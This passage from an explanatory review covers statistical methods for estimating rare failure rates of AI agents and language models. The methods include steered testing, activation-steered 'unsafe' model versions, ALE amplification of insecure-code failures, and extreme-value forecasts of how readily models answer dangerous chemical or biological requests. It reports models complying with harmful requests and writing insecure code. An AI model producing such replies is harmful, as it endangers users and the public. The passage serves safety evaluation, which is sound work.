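The first two rows are medians over five agents, and the last two are for 95% reliability. Steered testing saves less when estimating a failure rate than when searching for a failure, because the tests must cover every important kind of failure, while a search needs to find only one. The estimates also helped to choose among the 50 humanoid versions. After ordinary testing, 36 of them had not failed, so the evaluator had no basis for choosing among those 36. The version chosen using steered testing was more than three times as reliable.

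The method assumes that weaker agents fail in ways related to the finished agent's failures. In the car example, suppose that one track in 1,000 has a tunnel and that the finished car always crashes in tunnels. The predictor rates these tracks as easy because the weaker cars handled them. The true crash rate is then about 11 in 10,000, but if the steered tests include no tunnel, the estimate is still about 1 in 10,000. A run of 1,000 steered tests has a 40% chance of including a tunnel, compared with 63% for 1,000 ordinary tests.

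Uesato and colleagues suggest running ordinary tests alongside the steered ones and using the ordinary result if it contains several failures. This at most doubles the amount of testing, but it doesn't help with failures that are rare in both kinds of test.

Steering tests toward likely failures also causes more failures during testing. These failures hurt no one in a simulator, but in a hospital, steering would mean trying the agent on the patients it was most likely to injure.

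### Unsafe versions of a language model

A language model can give different replies to the same request, so a single safe reply is weak evidence of safety. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to several models. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of them when it gave its most likely reply, but 74% of them drew at least one harmful reply in 10,000 attempts.

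To estimate such probabilities from fewer replies, they altered the model's internal activity to make harmful replies more common, sampled from this unsafe version, and reweighted the replies by how likely the original model was to produce them. The estimates generally matched those from ordinary sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer replies.

The unsafe version must fail in the same ways as the original. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) uses "under-coverage" for cases where the unsafe version rarely produces some of the original's failures. Under-coverage makes the reweighted estimate unreliable, just as poor coverage in a log does.

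In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) measured how large the resulting error can be. They studied models trained to avoid insecure code, such as a password check whose running time can leak information about the password. ALE reverses the changes this training made to the model's word probabilities and continues until the failure is common. In the password example, 124 of 1,024 replies from one amplified version were insecure.

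ALE then uses the probabilities of those failures to calculate how fast the failure rate changes with amplification, and extends the trend back to the real model. This assumes the logarithm of the rate changes linearly with amplification. Of the 41 estimates the team checked against direct counts of failures, 37 were within a factor of three of the counted rate, including some for rates of a few in 100,000. Each set of estimates needed about 1,000 graded replies, plus ungraded ones to choose the amount of amplification.

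In one programming task, none of the insecure programs that the real model wrote appeared among the amplified model's failures. Reweighting estimated the failure rate at 1.3% of its true value, while ALE's trend line put it at 131%. In another task where the two models' failures overlapped little, reweighting gave 4% of the true rate and the trend line gave only 12%. An evaluator could not have predicted these errors, because measuring the overlap requires a large sample of the real model's failures.

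*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) samples only from the original model and periodically shifts effort towards unfinished replies whose internal signals suggest that a failure is coming.

All these methods need a reliable way to recognise a failure. If a failure occurs once in a million replies and the grader wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000, ordinary sampling produces about 100 false alarms for every real failure.

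### Extrapolating from near misses

The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues that there may be too many possible inputs to search thoroughly, and calls for estimates that don't depend on finding an input that causes a failure. Extrapolation can provide such estimates by using near misses. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's reply shows the unwanted behaviour. A prompt with a probability of 1 in 10,000 will almost certainly get a safe reply in a test, but it is much closer to causing a failure than one with a probability of 1 in 100 million.

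The method converts each probability to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that for the highest scores, the fraction S of prompts scoring above ψ often follows

$$\ln S(\psi)\approx a\psi+b$$

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting S to 1/n then gives the score that one prompt in n should exceed:

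$$\psi_n=-\frac{\ln n+b}{a}$$

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 1 in 100 million, and the riskiest has a probability of 1 in 10,000. Written as powers of ten, these are 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁴, so the exponent halved when the number of prompts grew tenfold. On the fitted line, it keeps halving:

| Number of prompts | Elicitation probability of the riskiest prompt | Source |
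|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | About 1 in 3 | Forecast |

The test would almost certainly contain no failures, but it predicts that a deployment with 100,000 prompts will include one with a 10% chance of causing a failure.

Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on prompts meant to get Claude models to explain how to make or use dangerous chemicals and biological agents. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Over a wider range of test and deployment sizes, 72% were within a factor of ten, and 34% of all forecasts were too low. The average error was a factor of about 50, so the forecasts outside the factor of ten must have missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average.

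Most of these forecasts estimated the chance of one exact sentence, which a developer can calculate from the model's word probabilities without generating any replies, but a model can give the same dangerous advice in many other words. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole replies and checked them for a key term, the forecasts were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average. The forecasts also correctly predicted whether any prompt's probability would exceed one half 75% of the time.

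Angell and colleagues used their reweighted estimates as the elicitation probabilities, which avoids relying on one exact sentence. They accurately predicted the worst-case risk in 70% of a set of 7,725 reworded requests from the other 30%. The test was easy because the larger group was little more than twice the size of the smaller one, and nearly all of the 309 original requests had rewordings in both.

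### When the sample contains no near misses

The forecast assumes that the line stays straight beyond the test data and that the test includes the kinds of prompt that will cause the worst failures. Jones and colleagues drew their test and deployment prompts from the same source and did not study what happens when users change their behaviour.

The second assumption can fail even when the prompts come from the same source. In the example above, suppose one prompt in 10,000 contains a rare file format that makes the model fail half the time. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of containing no such prompts. The line fitted to the other prompts predicts only about one prompt this dangerous in 5 million, about 500 times too few.

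In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, forecasting the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven language models. In one case, chosen to show a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts for 2,050 others was too low by a factor of about 60, so extrapolating only a short distance does not guarantee accuracy.

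The proposed remedy is to change the model so that its worst failures are easier to forecast. The training procedure repeatedly split a large set of tasks into a small test group and a large group standing in for deployment, then adjusted the model to reduce the forecast's error. It blocked adjustments that would have improved the forecast by making the model riskier.

This reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 in a game where a language model had to keep a password secret. It reduced the error by a factor of 14 in a reinforcement-learning task where an agent had to reach a goal without stepping on rare traps, but simply training the agent to earn more reward worked about as well.

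This training can prepare a model only for the rare situations in its training tasks. Williams and colleagues warn that a new model's abilities may create failures that old conversations don't bring out, even if the evaluator skews the sample towards misbehaviour. For example, if a new model is the first that can make bank payments, conversations with its predecessor may contain no mistaken payments or near misses.
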